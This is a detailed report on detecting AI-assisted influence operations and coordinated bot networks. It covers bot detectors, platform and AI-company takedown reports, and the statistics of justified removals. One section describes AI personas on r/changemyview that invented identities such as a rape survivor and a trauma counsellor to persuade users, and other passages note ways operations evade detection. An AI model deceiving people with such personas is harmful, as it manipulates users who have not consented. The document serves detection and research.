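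There is another reason to be cautious about the fox8 scores. The human accounts in that test came from four datasets named for the years 2017 to 2019, before ChatGPT existed. If the posts also date from those years, the human accounts' recorded activity could not overlap with the bots', which would make the bots unusually easy to find through synchronised activity or shared reposts.

The fox8 accounts varied their mix of posts, replies and reposts about as much as human accounts did, but switched between types of content more often. So while an unusually stable account is suspicious, a bot that writes with a language model may instead look too changeable.

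### BotDMM and the habits of model-driven accounts

*BotDMM* (Duan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector built specifically for bots that use language models. The detector classifies each account as a human, a traditional bot or a bot driven by a language model.

BotDMM divides an account's history into time slices. For each slice, one part of the system examines content, including the profile, the posts and a diagram of who did what to whom in each sentence. Another part examines structure by combining the account's data with data from connected accounts. A correction removes some of the overlap between the two parts, so that each adds information the other lacks.

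In the main test, BotDMM classified 88.3% of accounts correctly, compared with 85.6% for the best of 12 other methods. Duan and colleagues built the test's "language-model bots" by taking 3,000 existing Twitter bots and replacing their posts and profile descriptions with text from Chirper.ai, a social network whose users are all language models. They also simulated how each account's connections changed over time. A detector could do well on this test by learning the difference between writing on Chirper.ai and writing on Twitter, which would not help it recognise a persona that imitates Twitter users. Duan and colleagues list the reliance on Chirper.ai among the study's limitations.

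BotDMM did even better on the simulated Reddit accounts that Qiao and colleagues created, with 95.4% accuracy against 90.8% for the next-best method. RoBERTa, which used only text, reached 80.5%, so connections between accounts seem to help. The test was small, as the reported accuracies all fit a test set of 262 accounts, which would make the lead over the next-best method 12 accounts. One model ran every bot in the dataset, so BotDMM had already been trained on that model's writing.

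Even a perfect version would answer only the question about automation, not whether two accounts share an operator.

Duan and colleagues cite a study of Chirper.ai, where the accounts are run by language models and talk only to each other. It found that the accounts often disclosed personal details and formed distinctive networks, and that detectors not trained on such accounts struggled to tell them from real users. Personas trying to reach people may form different networks.

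The connections between accounts can be evidence of a common operator. According to Ariyarathne and colleagues, the fox8 accounts formed dense networks of mutual follows and often amplified each other's posts. In the simulation by Orlando and colleagues, campaign agents became more positive towards one another once they knew who their teammates were. Mutual praise is also common in fan communities, so it would be stronger evidence of a common operator if the accounts had no visible reason to know each other.

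### The experiment on r/changemyview

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used undisclosed AI accounts to comment on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes their mind, they award its author a symbol called a delta. The researchers' abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), presents this as a field experiment on persuasion, so they did not design it to test detection.

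The researchers launched 34 accounts. Ho (2025) reports that 21 of them were shadow-banned within two weeks, meaning Reddit hid their comments from other users without notifying the account holders. The researchers attributed the bans to Reddit's automated spam filters, according to *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, Administrata's copy of an article by the news site 404 Media.

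The other 13 accounts kept posting. In total, the experiment's accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. That is only about 15 a day between them. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses a smaller set of 1,532 comments released afterwards.

The remaining accounts became known because the researchers disclosed them. They contacted the moderators on 17 March, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators informed the forum's members on 26 April. That announcement, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), listed 13 accounts as still active. Reddit later removed accounts associated with the research team and sent the university formal legal demands, according to eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*.

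Reddit banned 21 of the 34 AI accounts early on, but this does not mean it detects 62% of AI accounts, because spam filters also react to behaviour unrelated to AI, such as a new account posting too quickly. The bans are better evidence of how well Reddit detects accounts run by the same operator. One operator controlled all 34, yet the other 13 remained active for months. Either Reddit's systems did not link the two groups, perhaps because the accounts did not share devices or internet connections, or the link was too weak for Reddit to act on.

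The usual coordination signals would probably have been weak. The accounts argued against whatever opinion a user had posted rather than promoting a common cause, so two of them could easily have taken opposite sides in different threads. A second language model estimated each user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from past posts, and the accounts used these estimates to personalise their arguments. The researchers also told the moderators that they had reviewed every comment by hand before posting it. A human reviewer can make the timing less regular and remove leaked instructions or refusals.

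The invented biographies may have been a better lead. In different comments, the AI claimed to be a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Any of these could be true of a real user. If one account claimed incompatible identities, its comment history would reveal the contradiction, though a single thread might not. The CMV Mod Team left the comments up so that members could read them in context.

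The case also shows why evidence of this kind is scarce. The moderators objected that nobody had consented to the experiment, and Ho reports that Reddit called it "improper and highly unethical". The researchers eventually decided not to publish.

### Whether people notice

The moderators' announcement does not mention any tip from a user before the researchers came forward. This is only weak evidence that nobody had noticed, since some members may have kept their suspicions to themselves or reported them privately. The moderators' instructions for commenting on the announcement suggest that accusing another user of being a fake AI account would normally risk breaking a forum rule.

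Human readers did little better than chance in the tests by Dawkins and colleagues, but judging a single post differs from judging an account. In a conversation, a suspicious user can ask follow-up questions, compare the answers with earlier comments, or see whether the account ever admits to being bored or wrong, though a sympathetic personal story may discourage people from asking. A realistic experiment would show people whole accounts, including many genuine ones, and let them ask questions.

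It would also have to count false accusations, which could easily outnumber correct ones if AI-run accounts are rare. Combining several readers' judgements would give better results if they judged independently, but people who see each other's accusations do not. Even if readers correctly identified an AI-run account, they would still not know whether its operator had any others.

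## How AI-assisted operations have been caught in practice

Most public evidence about real AI-assisted operations comes from the companies that caught them. Meta's March 2026 *Adversarial Threat Report* covers influence networks Meta removed in the last quarter of 2025, and the August 2026 edition mostly covers the first half of 2026. Every influence network in that edition used generative AI in some way, even if only to make a profile photo, so calling an operation AI-assisted no longer distinguishes it from the others.

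The cases below come from four OpenAI reports on operators who used ChatGPT: *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026), *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026), *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026), and a report of 8 October, which CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* summarises. X made a short statement in August, which Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) covered.

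| Operation | What AI did | Signal that exposed or linked the accounts | Who found it | Size and reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistani military network | Helped choose targets, wrote posts in English and Urdu, made videos of invented journalists | Not stated | Meta, after a tip from another company | 45 accounts and Pages; about 64,000 Facebook and 5,000 Instagram followers |
| Early-stage Iranian network | Made profile pictures | Infrastructure and shared behaviour, without details | Meta | 304 accounts and Pages; about 41,000 Instagram followers, negligible engagement |
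| Israeli network for hire | Wrote comments automatically | Not stated | Meta | 1,263 accounts and Pages; about 248,000 Instagram followers |
| Iranian personas aimed at the US | Made some of the content | Not stated | Meta | 35 accounts; about 79,400 Instagram followers |
| International Burke Institute (Russia) | Wrote posts, made photos and videos of invented experts | ChatGPT output that matched public posts | OpenAI, which alerted Meta | 24 accounts and Pages on Meta's platforms, with about 400 followers; Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 each |
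| Fish Food (Russia) | Wrote posts and comments, drafted proposals for clients | ChatGPT output that matched public posts | OpenAI | 57 to over 150,000 views per post in one batch |
| Data Center Bandwagon (China) | Wrote comments, made cartoons, edited work reports | ChatGPT output that matched public posts | OpenAI | Number of accounts not published; little or no engagement |
| Dark Clark (Russia) | Mostly wrote internal reports | The operators' own reports | OpenAI | Number of accounts not published; politicians commented publicly |
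| Bogus Bylines (Iran) | Edited and pitched articles by invented journalists | Not stated, though a location label pointed to Iran in at least one case | OpenAI | Seven bylines; almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets |
| Bot farm on X (China) | Probably made cartoons | Not stated | X | About 200,000 accounts, 200 of them posting about data centres; engagement not published |

Companies have a good reason to keep their detection signals secret, since operators can read the reports too, but outsiders then cannot check which methods worked. Meta said in August that it found the networks it caught through behavioural signals, technical indicators and network analysis, which covers nearly every method except reading the posts. It concluded that behavioural detection "remain[s] effective" against AI-enabled operations, but its evidence is a list of networks it caught, which would not include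 any that escaped.

### The Pakistani and Iranian networks of March

Meta attributes the Pakistani network to the public relations wing of the country's military. Its accounts used stolen photos of people in regional dress to pose as journalists and activists from the province of Balochistan, and they praised the central government. A blog called "The Balochistan Diaries" was behind the accounts, and it had a website and was also on X and YouTube. One of the invented journalists appeared in photorealistic AI-generated video interviews, which would once have needed an actor and a camera crew.

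This is the widest use of AI described in the March report, and Meta's own systems may not have detected it. The investigation began after Meta reviewed information from an unnamed company in the same industry. Meta doesn't describe the information or explain which signals confirmed it.

The Iranian network had two tiers. A small group of "creators" each had a detailed biography (one was an American political scientist with a PhD, another an Albanian cartoonist) and several AI-generated pictures of the same face. A larger ring of "amplifiers" liked, shared and commented on the creators' posts. The creators also reshared posts by well-known pro-Palestinian users and tagged them, probably hoping for a repost.

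The operators used clean devices and disguised their internet addresses, but Meta found them by combining evidence about infrastructure with patterns of behaviour that the accounts shared. Meta does not name those patterns. A ring of accounts used to boost a few others would produce dense reposting and mutual engagement, which a coordination network picks up. This may have been the decisive clue, but that is a guess.

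Meta says it caught the network in its infancy. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the network's English-language activity began in the summer of 2025, and Meta removed the network in the fourth quarter. But Meta also traces the operation to dozens of personas that had been sharing one another's posts on X since 2024, so it was new only on Meta's platforms.

The operators returned soon after the removal, and Meta monitored them. They stopped building elaborate personas and created accounts quickly, most of which did little except comment. Some accounts tried to join conversations about protests inside Iran, while others posed as Americans and lay dormant. Automated systems removed some of these accounts, and investigators removed the others they could link to the network. This is evidence that a takedown can make an operation less effective, at least for a while. However,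 it covers only the returning accounts that Meta recognised, which were probably the careless ones.

### Doppelganger's new methods

Doppelganger is a Russian operation known for websites that imitate real news outlets. Meta first reported it in 2022, and by late 2024 it was advertising in high volume on Meta's platforms. Its ads were images with a few words and no links, aimed mainly at Germany, France and Israel, and it made no attempt to build personas or an audience. Meta says its automated systems blocked most of these ads before anyone saw them.

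In late January 2026 the ads stopped for more than a month. They returned in March, now aimed at Hungary before its election, and went back to France and Germany in late May. Meanwhile the organisations behind Doppelganger had set up several smaller operations that behaved differently:

- The Social Design Agency, a Russian public relations company, ran 21 accounts and Pages that posed as local news brands in the EU and Ukraine. About 1,300 accounts followed the Pages.
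- ANO Dialog, a Russian state-linked organisation, ran 51 accounts and Pages aimed at Armenia's election. Its AI-generated videos kept the same faces as the profile photos, and its accounts often promoted genuine news articles that suited its aims.
- ANO Dialog and a Russian PR firm ran another 144 accounts, Pages and Groups. They published leading opinion polls about Moldova under the name of an invented research institute, then advertised the results as statistics.

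The operations published new content but reused some older methods and contractors. The Social Design Agency's ads sent readers through chains of redirects and showed the destination only to people in certain countries, as Doppelganger had done in 2023 and 2024. One of ANO Dialog's recent networks used the same contractor as Doppelganger. Generating new articles with a language model does not by itself change how traffic reaches a website or whom the operator pays.

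Two other networks in the August report left similar traces. A Russian network aimed at Hungary activated dormant Pages and renamed them all at once just before its campaign began. An operation run from Ukraine and Bulgaria used language models to write unique articles for its websites, but one cluster of accounts promoting its message still posted identical narratives within moments of each other.

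Meta says its own pressure led Doppelganger to change from one large operation to several small ones. That is plausible, since an operator whose ads rarely reach anyone has reason to try something else. But the timing also fits the elections in Hungary and Armenia, and Meta offers no evidence to distinguish the two explanations.

### Automated comments and 35 personas

The Israeli network comes closest to the popular image of an AI bot army. It worked for several clients and used an AI company's API to generate comments in bulk. Clusters of fake accounts posted relevant comments on the main accounts' posts, which made the main accounts look popular and helped them reach more people through the platform's ranking system. The operators called this method "Mother-Child". Meta takes it as a sign that AI is changing from a writing tool into part of the systems that run these operations.

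This operation was still less capable than the swarm that Schroeder and colleagues forecast. Meta described the commenting accounts as "lower-sophistication", and they existed to boost a few main accounts. Meta does not report that the commenting accounts had memories, planned anything or adapted to people's replies.

The Iranian network's 31 Instagram accounts and four Facebook accounts posed as activists, students and graphic designers in cities such as San Diego and Atlanta. They ran political meme pages and tagged real journalists and politicians to ask for collaborations. They connected only through American and Canadian IP addresses. Meta found them in an internal investigation but does not say what prompted it.

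The 31 Instagram accounts had about 79,400 followers, or roughly 2,600 each. The early-stage Iranian network of March had 294 Instagram accounts and about 41,000 followers, or 140 each. The smaller network therefore had about 18 times as many followers per account. Nobody outside Meta knows how many of the followers were real people or whether they paid attention, and meme pages may attract followers more easily than a fictitious political scientist.

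### How AI companies match outputs to public posts

A platform has to infer that differently worded tweets from separate accounts have a common source, but the company that runs the language model may have a record of it, which is more direct evidence than any embedding or timing test gives. OpenAI's February case, Fish Food, involved ChatGPT accounts connected to Rybar, a pro-Kremlin brand with a large Telegram following. Dagens' *ChatGPT accounts linked to Russian network used to fuel covert influence campaign* describes one prompt that produced seven tweets, which six X accounts then posted. Many of the accounts that posted the operation's comments declared no connection with Rybar.

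The published cases suggest a procedure along these lines:

1. Investigators find suspicious users. OpenAI doesn't disclose what first draws its attention, but the prompts often look odd as a set. In the June cases, people wrote in Simplified Chinese through VPNs and asked for batches of short comments in English, in the voice of ordinary Americans. In the Burke case, the operators wrote in Russian and told ChatGPT to hide any sign that the author was Russian.
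2. They search public posts for the text or images that the model produced. An exact match on a long, specific sentence is very unlikely to be a coincidence. A match on "Great point, well said" is worth nothing.
3. They look at the accounts that posted the material, and use ordinary coordination signals to find others.
4. They ban the ChatGPT users and may pass the findings to platforms.

The first step is hard because, as Gleicher noted, most of what operations post could pass for ordinary political speech. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, made a similar point about Russian troll farms in an OpenAI forum discussion. A single request to write such a post would look like any other request for writing help, so suspicion has to come from the volume of requests, the instructions or the surrounding conversation.

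OpenAI's second June case illustrates the third step and shows that the evidence is weaker for accounts further from the original match. A group of users whom OpenAI calls "Tech and Tariffs" had generated comments and cartoons against American trade policy, and OpenAI found these on X. It had separately noticed X accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT had leaked their data. None of those accounts appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so OpenAI had no text to match. But they repeatedly interacted with the Tech and Tariffs accounts, and some reposted a post that ChatGPT had written for one of its users.

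Accounts from both groups once quoted the same tweet by an unrelated user within a few hours. OpenAI checked every account that had quoted it and judged them all inauthentic. All had appeared in late 2025 and had few or no followers. X seems to have suspended them without knowing of OpenAI's findings, which gives that judgement some independent support. OpenAI concluded that the two groups were probably parts of one network. It also found a shared set of images that pointed to an older Chinese operation, but said this was not enough to establish a link.

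Even an exact match between ChatGPT output and a post establishes only that a certain user generated the text and a certain account posted it. The user might be a contractor who delivers comments to someone else. In the Fish Food case, OpenAI could not confirm how all the material reached the accounts, some of which also posted things its models had not written.

### Operators who wrote their own case files

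Besides matching, an AI company can see the paperwork that people running influence operations ask its chatbot to edit.

The users behind Data Center Bandwagon had ChatGPT edit work reports about their accounts. The reports described how they aimed to build believable, everyday personas on Facebook and keep the platform from noticing that the accounts were coordinated. From this and other material, OpenAI inferred that the users probably belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. This would be very hard to infer from published content alone, such as a cartoon about electricity prices.

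The Dark Clark case, from the October report, depended even more on this kind of evidence. Its Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. Darren Linvill of Clemson University said in KIOS's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that they were using AI as a shortcut, as many people do, but it helped get them caught.

Such reports show what the operators intended but are poor evidence of what they achieved, because they exaggerate the results. According to CNA, the operators asked ChatGPT to find events in the target countries that they could take credit for, even if they had no part in them. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* adds that internal reports inflated the campaigns' effectiveness with misleading calculations. OpenAI could not corroborate some of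 the operators' claims, including one about an attempt to spread fake "leaked" recordings in Bolivia.

### What each company cannot see

An AI company can see the prompts that operators give its own model, which a platform cannot. But it lacks the platform's device and log-in records, and it misses any work done without its model. OpenAI saw only a small part of the operation behind the International Burke Institute, an invented think tank that claimed to be in Israel. The operators used ChatGPT to write promotional posts, but the institute's website, with its "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia, used no text from OpenAI's models. OpenAI checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere, sometimes under the wrong author's name. One article on migration appeared under the name and photo of an Australian food scientist.

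The posts that ChatGPT wrote led OpenAI to the site. Once somebody looked, it was easy to establish the copying and to spot an article that called Germany's governing parties "the Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages, so the phrase was almost certainly a botched machine translation of "traffic-light coalition". Neither the copying nor the mistranslation had anything to do with ChatGPT.

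Meta removed the institute's accounts after OpenAI shared its findings. Meta also gave OpenAI details of a Russian network aimed at African countries, and OpenAI found and removed the network's users. Public reports can also help companies identify operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) linked an operation that Anthropic had exposed earlier that year to the actor behind "A2Z", an operation OpenAI had disrupted in 2024. The actor had moved from one company's model to another's, and OpenAI credits Anthropic's detailed account for the discovery.

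Sharing does not help if the operator runs an open-weight model (one that anybody can download) on their own computers, because no company then has a log of the prompts. The cases that AI companies publish therefore over-represent people who chose a commercial chatbot and told it what they were doing. A Chinese strategy that OpenAI described in February emphasised locally run Chinese models, but the Chinese users in its June report used American AI to attack American AI. OpenAI found this ironic and does not know why they did it.

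### X and the 200,000 accounts

On 27 August 2026, X said it had identified a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. About 200 of them had posted about American AI and energy policy, complaining about electricity prices and sharing cartoons of data-centre operators getting rich at the public's expense. Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm posting anti-AI data center* reported that the bots had probably used ChatGPT for the images.

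What X did next is uncertain. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* reported a removal, while Axios wrote that it was unclear what action, if any, X would take. X did not answer Axios's questions.

Renée DiResta used to study takedowns at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which published more than 70 analyses of them between 2019 and 2024. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, she asks how much engagement the 200 accounts got, what the other 199,800 were doing, and whether the 200 were a dedicated campaign or one theme in a large spam business. X has not answered these questions. DiResta thinks the accounts look like part of the network OpenAI described in June, and finds it remarkable that almost three months passed between the two announcements.

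Linvill reconstructed some of the activity and, according to DiResta, found that the network had essentially no audience. DiResta also writes that politicians were already inflating the number of accounts from 200 to 200,000. A University of Pennsylvania survey from early August, which Axios cites, found that 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area. About 200 accounts without an audience can't explain much of that opposition. X's owner and OpenAI both depend on data centres, so both have an interest in who is blamed for it.

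DiResta describes how outsiders used to check such claims. In October 2022, Twitter gave researchers the posts of six networks that it had connected to China and Iran, all aimed at the US midterm elections. Twitter had technical evidence of where the accounts were, and the researchers could examine what the accounts had done and whether anyone had responded. Of the 705,864 tweets, 592,333 (84%) had no likes.

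### Fake fronts with few accounts

The October cases reached further than these networks, and they relied far less on fake social media accounts.

In Dark Clark, a fabricated persona called Mia Clark ran the "Social Research Center", a front organisation for Latin America. The centre employed local people to interview experts and write reports. OpenAI believes these employees did not know they were working for Russians. According to CNA, OpenAI considered this the most complex front identity it had disrupted in two and a half years.

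The same operators also claimed to have impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. KIOS reports that a Peruvian outlet confirmed one such event had taken place at a school. A Polish news report followed, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country. AI-made material was a minority of the operators' work, and this deception depended on convincing a head teacher with a letter.

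The Iranian operation, Bogus Bylines, invented seven American or other Western journalists. Its users had ChatGPT polish long articles, mostly about the conflict between the US and Iran, and draft emails to editors. Between July 2025 and October 2026, about a dozen real outlets published or syndicated almost 100 of the articles. OpenAI thinks the work looked like that of a company for hire but could not identify the company.

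Some of the fake journalists had social media accounts to make them look genuine. In at least one case, a platform's transparency settings showed that the accounts were based in Iran. An editor who had checked the location label would have had a strong reason not to publish. This is a rare example of a public account record contradicting an AI-assisted persona, though published reports don't suggest that the label started the investigation.

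A coordination detector would have found very little in either operation. Seven writers who each send articles to editors don't need to share links, repost one another or act at the same time.

### How far the operations reached

OpenAI rates operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far material spreads beyond the accounts that first posted it.

| Operation | Main route to an audience | Category |
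|---|---|---|
| Data Center Bandwagon; Tech and Tariffs | Fake accounts on X | 1 |
| Bogus Bylines, comments | Fake social media accounts | 2 |
| International Burke Institute | Posts on several platforms, Telegram channels | 3, lower end |
| Bogus Bylines, articles | Real news outlets | 4 |
| Dark Clark | Front organisation, real events and press coverage | 5 |

The two ratings for Bogus Bylines come from *OpenAI Bans Russia and Iran-Linked Accounts Over Secret Influence Operations*, an article on the cryptocurrency news site CoinGape. The other ratings come from OpenAI's reports or CNA.

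This pattern is partly built into the scale. An operation moves up when its material crosses into new settings, so getting an article into a newspaper or a reaction from a politician raises its category almost by definition. An operation can reach Category 5 without changing many people's minds, or even being noticed by many people. However, OpenAI also looked at the campaigns' impact and, KIOS reports, found that those that placed stories in established media appeared to have reached more people than those that used fake social media accounts.

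Nimmo made a similar point when OpenAI published its first cases, telling Michigan Public (2024) that AI could increase output and improve translation but did not solve the main problem, distribution. The Fish Food batch fits this well, because the writing probably doesn't explain why some of its tweets got far more views than others. The tweets came from the same prompt, but their views ranged from 57 to more than 150,000. The accounts involved had between 827 and over 600,000 followers.

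Follower counts are a weak substitute for views. The early-stage Iranian network had about 41,000 Instagram followers but, in Meta's judgement, negligible engagement from real communities. Views are better but include people who scrolled past, and likes can come from an operation's own accounts. The useful number would be engagement by accounts unconnected to the operation, but none of the reports includes it. Calculating it requires the platform's data and a reliable list of the operation's members.

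Some operators may be changing their methods in response. Two Six Technologies, a contractor that sells this kind of analysis, trained models to recognise inauthentic accounts on X and compared pro-Russian with pro-Chinese ones from 2024 to 2026. It concludes that both use AI to add images and translate posts for new audiences, and that operations are adapting to stand out from AI slop and avoid platforms' bot detection. The company used its own software to select the accounts, so the trend may partly reflect what that software recognises well.

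### Whether hiding costs influence

DiResta sums up years of takedown research by saying that evidence of effort is not evidence of impact. Her claim and the swarm forecast are mostly about different things, since she describes what operations have achieved so far, while Schroeder and colleagues predict what better ones could do. Her figures from 2022 show that most fake accounts had no audience before language models arrived, and poor writing was only one possible reason. Because the figures predate ChatGPT, they are not evidence that AI fails to help.

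The forecast assumes that a swarm could fabricate a consensus and remain undetected. These aims conflict for networks that depend on many accounts, because the accounts have to gather somewhere to look like a crowd. The Israeli network's comments helped its main accounts only because they piled up in the same place, and the Iranian amplifiers could make a post look popular only by engaging with that post. If such accounts spread out until a detector could no longer connect them, each would be a lone stranger voicing an opinion to few followers. Schroeder and colleagues would still expect readers to mistake this scattered agreement for consensus, but none of the operations above provides evidence that this has worked.

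The trade-off is much weaker for an operation that reaches people through somebody else's audience. Bogus Bylines needed only seven names because it reached readers through newspapers. The 35 Iranian personas tagged journalists and politicians, probably to reach their audiences too. A small operation like this can reach people with little social media activity, which makes it harder to detect than a swarm of chatbots.

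Such an operation can still be exposed in other ways. An editor can ask for a phone call, a reader can discover that an article is someone else's work, and a local employee can start to wonder who pays their salary. These checks would not require access to anyone's log-in data, but someone has to make them. About a dozen outlets published articles by the seven invented journalists, apparently without doing so.

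## From a flagged group of accounts to a justified removal

A detector produces a list of accounts that behave alike. Before removing them for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, a platform needs to know that they act together and that they deceive people about who runs them or about their independence. Similar behaviour is only partial evidence of coordination and no evidence of deception. It also does not establish that the accounts share an operator, since strangers can behave alike.

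Companies organise the work differently, but it has roughly six steps:

| Step | What it needs to establish | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Expanding the cluster | Further accounts belong with the original ones | One trait that many strangers also have |
| Human review | Ordinary causes do not explain the similarity | A second look at the detector's score |
| Evidence of deception | The accounts mislead people about who runs them or their independence | Similar posts, or a missing real name |
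| Attribution | Who runs the accounts and, separately, who ordered or paid for them | A location, a language or a guess about who benefits |
| Removal | The evidence covers every account on the list | A chain of weak links to a guilty account |
| Watching for a return | New accounts have the same operator as the old ones | The same political message |

### How many of the flags are wrong

Suppose 1,000 of a platform's million accounts are coordinated, and a detector finds 80% of them. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 ordinary accounts. Only 800 of its 10,790 flags are correct, a precision of 7.4%.

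| False-positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 800 | 9,990 | 7.4% |
| 0.1% | 800 | 999 | 44% |
| 0.05% | 800 | about 500 | 62% |
| 0.004% | 800 | about 40 | 95% |

Google reported a false-positive rate below 0.05% for its cluster termination system, though only among channels that were already candidates. Better recall would barely improve precision. In a population of about a million accounts, a detector that found all 1,000 coordinated accounts at a 1% false-positive rate would still have a precision of only 9.1%.

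Human review can remove many of the false positives. Suppose reviewers confirm 90% of the coordinated accounts they see and wrongly confirm 5% of the ordinary ones. Of the 10,790 flagged accounts, they would confirm 720 coordinated and about 500 ordinary ones, raising precision from 7.4% to 59%. At ten minutes per account, the review would take about 1,800 hours, roughly a year's work for one person.

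The calculation also assumes that ordinary accounts wrongly flagged by the detector are no more likely than other ordinary accounts to be misjudged by a reviewer. This is optimistic if the reviewer looks at the same matching posts that triggered the detector. A useful review adds new evidence, such as device records or the accounts' posts on other subjects.

Judging groups instead of single accounts helps because fifty accounts rarely all match one another by coincidence. But ordinary accounts form close-knit groups too, and when Iannucci and colleagues pooled several types of action, these groups made up most of what they flagged. A mistake about a group also does more damage, since one wrong decision about a fan club removes all its members.

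### Expanding and reviewing the cluster

Investigators usually start from the accounts they are surest about and look for others that share devices, payment cards, registration patterns or unusual links with them. Confidence falls with each step away from the original accounts. If every link has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, an account three links away has only a 73% chance of belonging to the group. Requiring direct ties to several confirmed members is safer.

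Reviewers also need to compare the cluster with ordinary people who care about the same subject, because some methods produce a suspicious group whatever the data contain. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) uses a dataset of tweets about the 2019 UK general election, in which the "coordinated" accounts are influential users connected by the top 1% of similarity scores. There is always a top 1%, so this rule would have produced a list even if nobody had coordinated. Di Marco and colleagues call the accounts coordinated but make no claim about whether they were inauthentic, because the data cannot establish that.

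Several kinds of ordinary user are especially likely to set off a detector:

- Activists may agree on a hashtag and an hour in advance and post text that an organiser has supplied. If a protest brings many newcomers to a platform, their accounts can look like a bulk registration.
- Fan groups repost the same few accounts all day and praise one another. Members often use an invented name and a photo of the star, which can look like a stolen identity.
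- News aggregators publish the same agency stories within minutes of one another and link to the same pages.
- People who write with AI may share phrases with strangers who use the same model.

These errors can also fall unevenly on different political camps, as they did in the *TeleTwin* tests. A reviewer should therefore work out what they would expect to see if the accounts were innocent, and check for it. Real fans of a singer probably posted about her before the suspicious week and disagree about which album is best. An aggregator's posts should follow the agencies' stories whichever side the stories help. Neither check is conclusive, because a well-made persona can also have a history and express opinions.

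### What counts as evidence of deception

Good evidence contradicts something the accounts lead people to believe. Log-in records might show that a "nurse from Ohio" has logged in from another country for months, or that twenty supposed strangers post from one phone. Reviewers may find that a profile photo belongs to somebody else. An AI company may have the instructions an operator used to invent the persona.

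A pseudonym alone is much weaker evidence, and so are separate accounts for separate parts of someone's life. But someone who signs a petition from two accounts, posing as two independent people, deceives readers about how much support it has.

Investigators often have direct evidence for only some of the accounts in a cluster. Suppose they check a random 30 accounts out of 300 and find that all 30 are fake. If 27 of the 300 were genuine, a sample of 30 would miss all of them about one time in twenty. The result is strong evidence that most of the cluster is fake, but the cluster could still include a couple of dozen real people. Checking the accounts with the weakest ties to the rest would be a better way to find them.

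### Attribution

Identifying who operates a network does not necessarily reveal who ordered it. DiResta writes that Twitter might conclude from technical signals that a network was operating from China without knowing whether the Chinese government directed it or what it was trying to accomplish. A contractor with a government client may also have commercial clients, so identifying the company may not show who paid for a particular set of posts.

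Investigators can also go wrong by inferring who is responsible from who benefits. During the White Paper protests in China in late 2022, Twitter searches for Chinese place names returned floods of spam, including betting advertisements. Researchers suspected the Chinese government, but DFRLab's *Spambots continue to suppress speech and enable harassment of the Chinese community* (2024) concluded that the bots were trying to sell their services and had drowned out the protest posts by coincidence. A platform could justifiably remove the spam under either explanation, but accusing a government requires evidence that distinguishes between them.

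Similar activity can even make separate governments appear to cooperate. In *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations* (2023), Wang and colleagues added up the retweets, quotes, replies and mentions between different states' operations and concluded that thirteen states were deliberately working together. As described earlier, Pantè and colleagues found no statistical evidence of this when they compared the operations with ordinary accounts.

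Their data covered 26 operations from 16 countries. For retweets and replies, they gave each account i a suspiciousness score with respect to another state c:

score = (Sᵢ꜀ ÷ Sᵢ) × (Sᵢ꜀ ÷ P꜀)

Here Sᵢ꜀ is the number of times the account retweeted (or replied to) that state's accounts, Sᵢ is its total number of retweets (or replies), and P꜀ is the number of original posts by that state's accounts. Suppose five of an account's 20 retweets are of an operation that has published 100 original posts. Its score is 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125. A second account also retweets an operation five times, so a simple count would treat the two alike. But the second account made 2,000 retweets in total, and the operation it retweeted published 10,000 original posts, so its score is 10,000 times lower.

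Pantè and colleagues also measured five kinds of similarity, such as shared links and shared hashtags. When they combined all the accounts, Russia, China and Iran appeared to coordinate. They then used the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all the scores and checks whether the operations' scores tend to be higher than those of ordinary users. For Armenia and Russia, which had seemed connected through shared retweets, the p-value was 0.39, so the test did not show a significant difference.

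Pantè and colleagues found the ordinary accounts by searching for the operations' hashtags, and they warn that these searches may have been too broad or too narrow. Some operations were also small (29 accounts for Qatar and 11 for Bangladesh), so the test could easily have missed a modest effect. Cooperation through only a few go-between accounts would also be hard to detect, because most scores would stay the same. The study is therefore better at showing that the original evidence was inadequate than at ruling out cooperation.

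### Removing the network and watching for its return

Meta removes a network's accounts and Pages together because it believes this makes returning harder for the operators. Piecemeal removal would let them see which accounts had survived and copy those. But anyone flagged by mistake loses their account along with the rest. A platform could reduce this harm by removing only the accounts it is sure of and asking the owners of the doubtful ones to verify themselves, although this would warn the operators.

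Removing a network early also means acting on less evidence. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, argues for early removal even when most accounts get little engagement, because together they can influence a platform's recommendations and may later go viral. The case for waiting is stronger if the accounts have almost no audience and the evidence of deception is thin.

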